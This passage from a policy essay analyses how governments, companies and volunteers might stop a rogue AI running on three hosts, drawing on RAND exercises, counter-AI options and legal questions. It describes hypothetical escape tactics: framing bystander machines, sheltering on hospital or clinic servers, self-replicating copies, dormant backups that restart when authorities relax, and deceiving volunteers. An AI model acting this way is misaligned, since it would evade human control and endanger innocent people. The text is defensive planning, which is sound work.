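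Two of the groups discussed how the government should address the public, but neither reached a consensus on what civilians should do. Some players thought a threat this large might call for something like civil defence, with civilians perhaps destroying machines that could become dangerous. Others called this vigilantism and warned that it could destroy systems needed to end the crisis, or make the damage worse. Both groups agreed that the government would need effective messages either way.

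The players were discussing a fictional scenario, so the exercise can't show whether any response would work. About two-thirds of them were analysts rather than officials, and the scenario was far worse than three copies stealing passwords. The exercise is better evidence of how such a committee might reason under pressure. For instance, players said they would act more aggressively if they were unsure whether more attacks were coming. A government might therefore be more tempted to strike when it knows little about the attacker.

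### An AI that can choose what its attackers find

A rogue AI that detects people hunting for it could influence where they look. It could route its attacks through a hospital's server, plant passwords it has stolen on a rival company's machine, or join the volunteers' chat under a false name and post an address for them to attack. If it needed a hospital offline, it could trick well-meaning volunteers into taking it down. Volunteers could also hit the wrong target without being deceived, as they would have in July 2026, when the container they would have hit belonged to a bystander.

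The parties with the most authority to act are also the hardest to fool. The cloud company can check whether the rented server holds the model before suspending anything, and the university can inspect its own machine. Volunteers see only an internet address that appears to be sending attacks. Outsiders should at least phone the owner before acting, using a number they didn't get from the suspicious server.

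The AI could also run on a machine that other people depend on, so that attacking it would harm them. The third host might be a small company that keeps a local clinic's records on the same machine. An attacker who knew only the machine's address would not know about the records until the clinic's staff could no longer open them.

### Scattered copies and lost evidence

Shutting down one copy may warn the others, since copies that check in with each other would notice that one had gone silent. Suppose the cloud company suspends the first copy at once, but the university takes two days to respond. If each surviving copy needs a day to find a suitable server and copy itself there, the two survivors become four after one day and eight after two. When the university then disconnects its server, seven copies remain.

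That is a pessimistic assumption, because servers with enough specialised chips are expensive and their owners tend to notice when someone else is using them. But it makes timing important. If the AI is only stealing, it is probably worth waiting a few hours so that the cloud company and the university can disconnect their copies at the same moment. If the AI is about to kill people, whoever can lawfully cut off a copy should do so immediately.

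Some copies may not be running. Gruetzemacher describes how an AI could split its model across many people's home devices and leave behind a small program that reads the news and restarts the AI when the authorities seem to be relaxing their measures. This is hypothetical, and Gruetzemacher expects a model running across such devices to suffer long delays. But a simpler backup on a rented disk would survive an attack on all three hosts, and nobody would see any traffic from it until the AI used it.

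This makes evidence more valuable than it would be with ordinary malware. Investigators need to know which version of the model is running, what it has been trying to do, which passwords it holds, and where else it runs. That information may exist only on the machine that volunteers are about to wipe. Some of RAND's players wanted to capture copies of the AI and study them.

Cutting the network connection and then copying the disk and memory would preserve most of this. A volunteer who breaks in from abroad can't cut the connection first, because they need it too. The captured copy may also be as dangerous as the original, so it would be better for the developer or the police to look after it than a volunteer.

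### Defenders who get in each other's way

Suppose the police have asked the cloud company to leave the first copy running for six hours so that they can trace its messages to the other two. Volunteers who also want to stop the AI, but don't know about the trace, flood the server with traffic. The messages stop, the police lose the trail, and the AI moves the second copy.

AI makes this problem worse because defenders will use AI agents too. A volunteer's agent that scans a network, tries passwords and copies files looks very much like the rogue AI it is hunting. Two groups could mistakenly attack each other's agents and both report success. Cooper and Chertoff warn companies in the US programme that an agent that exceeds its limits is, by definition, outside government supervision and could create significant liability. Volunteers' agents would lack that supervision even when they stayed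 within their limits.

### When the "rogue" system is lawful

Whether an AI is rogue depends on what its user intended, which outsiders can rarely see. The NSA (2026) describes a control incident as one in which AI agents take significant real-world actions outside their user's intent, such as unauthorised network activity, moving sensitive data or breaking into systems. By this test, an AI agent that collects a rival company's public prices is not rogue, because it is doing what its user wants, but the rival might still call it rogue if that served its interests.

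Governments could misuse the label in more serious ways. Suppose an exiled dissident runs an AI system that analyses leaked documents and publishes the results. The government the dissident fled would see a willing host in a country that won't cooperate, just as American officials see the third host. If calling a system a "rogue AI" gave outsiders a general licence to attack it, that government could claim the dissident's system was out of control and invite the public to attack it, and some volunteers would probably believe the claim.

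The third host could say that the AI is doing what he asked. If that is true, he is responsible for the thefts, and the case is ordinary cybercrime. The authorities would then have a human suspect, which would make both a warrant and the US programme easier to use.

### Measures much larger than the problem

If the AI spread far beyond three hosts, governments might consider drastic measures. RAND's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three of them for a scenario in which an AI is spreading across the world and threatens both human well-being on a large scale and the survival of the US government. It concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable.

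The first is to detonate nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Buildings would shield many computers, and large computing facilities might be among the best protected. The pulse could badly damage the power and telephone networks that people would need to respond to whatever the AI did next. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear attack and retaliate.

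Shutting down the internet would disrupt finance, traffic control, emergency services and industry. The shutdown would probably be incomplete, because the internet has too many alternative routes and too many owners in different countries. A capable AI might keep communicating over the remaining connections. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would have to organise its removal without the internet.

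Vermeer's third option is to release other AI software against the rogue AI. One version would spread widely and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs. Another would find and delete the AI's copies. Vermeer considers both relatively more likely to work, but highly speculative. The second might need as much independence as its target, in which case people could lose control of it too.

Private individuals cannot set off a nuclear weapon or shut down the internet, but a skilled programmer could release a program that spreads by itself, so this third option matters most for outsiders. Welchia's author did much the same in 2003 with a far simpler program. Vermeer prefers to include an off switch but treats it as optional because the rogue AI might find and use it. A volunteer who left it out for that reason would release a program that, like the rogue AI, nobody could recall.

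None of this would be proportionate against three hosts. Even cutting power to the cloud company's data centre would affect thousands of customers to stop one server. Gruetzemacher sensibly suggests that officials should use a damaging measure only when the incident's harm is on roughly the same scale as the harm the measure would cause. The framework also requires more senior approval as the measures become more severe.

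Vermeer puts more hope in preparation than in drastic action by one country. If governments and companies agreed on plans in advance, they could act together quickly at the local, regional and national levels. Acting against an AI on three hosts would require only the smallest version of such a plan.

### What coordination would need

**Someone has to declare that a system is rogue.** The developer can recognise its model but may prefer to keep an escape quiet, while a victim may see only an intrusion. The declaration also needs a threshold, because if escapes are common, nobody would pay attention to a public alarm for each one. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that many researchers at leading AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of escapes from tests may have happened over the summer.

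The federal guidance that Johnson describes is voluntary and concerns companies' own testing. It recommends that they write policies on when to take a model or test offline, and that senior executives be more involved in decisions to pause or restart work. This could help in the first hour after a model escapes, but a university in Germany needs to hear from someone other than the company that lost the model.

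A workable declaration might need technical evidence that identifies the model, a statement from the developer that nobody authorised its actions, and the signature of a judge or an official outside the developer. It should expire after a few days unless someone renews it, and it should not give anyone permission to break in. Its purpose would be to let a cloud company or university trust the report and act on its own machine.

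**The list of targets has to be shared but not public.** It should record each machine's owner, the evidence against the machine, who is contacting the owner, and whether anyone has preserved the data. The cloud company needs to see its own entry and the agreed time for disconnection, but not the university's details. The people keeping the list also need a communication channel that the AI can't read. Players in one of RAND's four runs thought the AI in their scenario would probably have compromised ordinary telecoms. For three hosts, though, phone calls to known people would probably be enough.

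Cooper and Chertoff recall that an earlier US presidential directive set up a robust process for checking government cyber operations against each other. The first Trump administration abolished it in 2018 so that commanders could act more freely. The White House memorandum of August 2026 requires a new process for the company programme and requires participating companies to report an imminent attack on critical infrastructure immediately. Volunteers and foreign universities are outside this process, so someone would have to give them a contact to call.

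**Whoever acts needs a rule for when to stop.** For a single machine, the rule could be fairly simple: stop if the machine turns out to belong to someone else, if it supports medical or emergency services, or if the police need it left alone. A rule for the whole campaign is harder, because nobody can prove that no copies remain. Gruetzemacher would keep measures against a hostile AI in place until someone had verified that the threat was gone, so the measures might never end. The FBI's PlugX warrants are a better model, because each one expired and the FBI could continue only if a judge granted a new one.

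**Innocent owners need compensation.** Whether they get it now depends largely on who made the mistake. According to Cooper and Chertoff, the Supreme Court recently ruled in a case about the contractor Fluor that contractors can't claim the government's immunity for conduct the government did not specifically order or authorise. An approved company that entered the German university's machine through its own mistake might therefore have to pay. If the company was following orders and officials had given it the wrong address, the university might get nothing.

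A public fund could pay owners quickly regardless of who was at fault, and the government could later try to recover the money from the developer. This would be cheap for three hosts, since the university might lose a week of computing time. Owners would also be more willing to agree, because a department head is more likely to disconnect the cluster on a Saturday night if she knows that somebody will pay for the lost work.

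**Volunteers need a lawful task.** They could find the servers' owners, phone them in their own language, explain how to disconnect a machine, and check their own organisations' systems for the model's fingerprint. They could also record how they traced each address so that the police can check their work.

American agencies would have to be careful about how they accept this help because, as Cooper and Chertoff note, the Antideficiency Act generally prohibits federal employees from accepting voluntary services for the government. The Act makes an exception for emergencies that threaten life or property, but officials might not want to rely on it while the AI is only stealing passwords. Volunteers could avoid the problem by working through a state corps or a non-profit group such as Shadowserver, if either had arranged this beforehand.

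### When officials are too slow

Now suppose the third copy has got into a water company's control system and seems about to poison the supply. The host's government does not answer, American officials are still collecting approvals, and a volunteer has found a way into the host's computers. Forbidding the volunteer to act would protect an accomplice's property at the risk of many people's lives.

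The need for speed strengthens the case for private action. Gruetzemacher describes a short period after an escape when an AI still depends on a few machines that defenders could identify. An AI with three copies is probably still in that period, which could end during a week of paperwork. Officials may also lack the skills to act. Many of RAND's players thought the government's current capabilities would be insufficient, and many noted that people with AI expertise mostly work for private companies.

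If the volunteer was right about everything and saved lives, few people would want them imprisoned, and a prosecutor could decline to bring charges. But a law that permitted such attacks would also cover people who were wrong. From outside, the willing host's server looks the same as a hijacked clinic's, and the AI may have arranged the evidence. Volunteers would also have to decide for themselves when officials had taken too long, so the most impatient people would reach that conclusion first.

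The attack might not protect the water supply, because if the other two copies have the same passwords, either could take over within minutes. The water company could instead disconnect its control system from the internet and run the plant by hand. That is lawful, it works against every copy, and the company doesn't need to know where any of them are. The volunteer would therefore help most by phoning the water company.

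Even if the victim can't disconnect, only one copy matters, and the host is certainly an accomplice, the volunteer should tell a government how to get into the server, provided that government can use the information. The government might also make a mistake, and *Trump Authorizes Private Sector Participation in Offensive Cyber Operations* (Coker, 2026) reports warnings about escalation and attribution even for a programme under federal direction. But a government can ask its own agencies what they know about the server, call the state where the server is, and pay for the damage.

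The remedy for slow official approval is to speed it up. The White House memorandum already tells the centre that runs the company programme to use automation where appropriate. The centre could also keep an official on duty day and night who can approve a narrow, prepared operation within an hour, provided the law allowed that kind of operation. Japan's emergency procedure, which lets police act before the independent commission approves, is a possible model.
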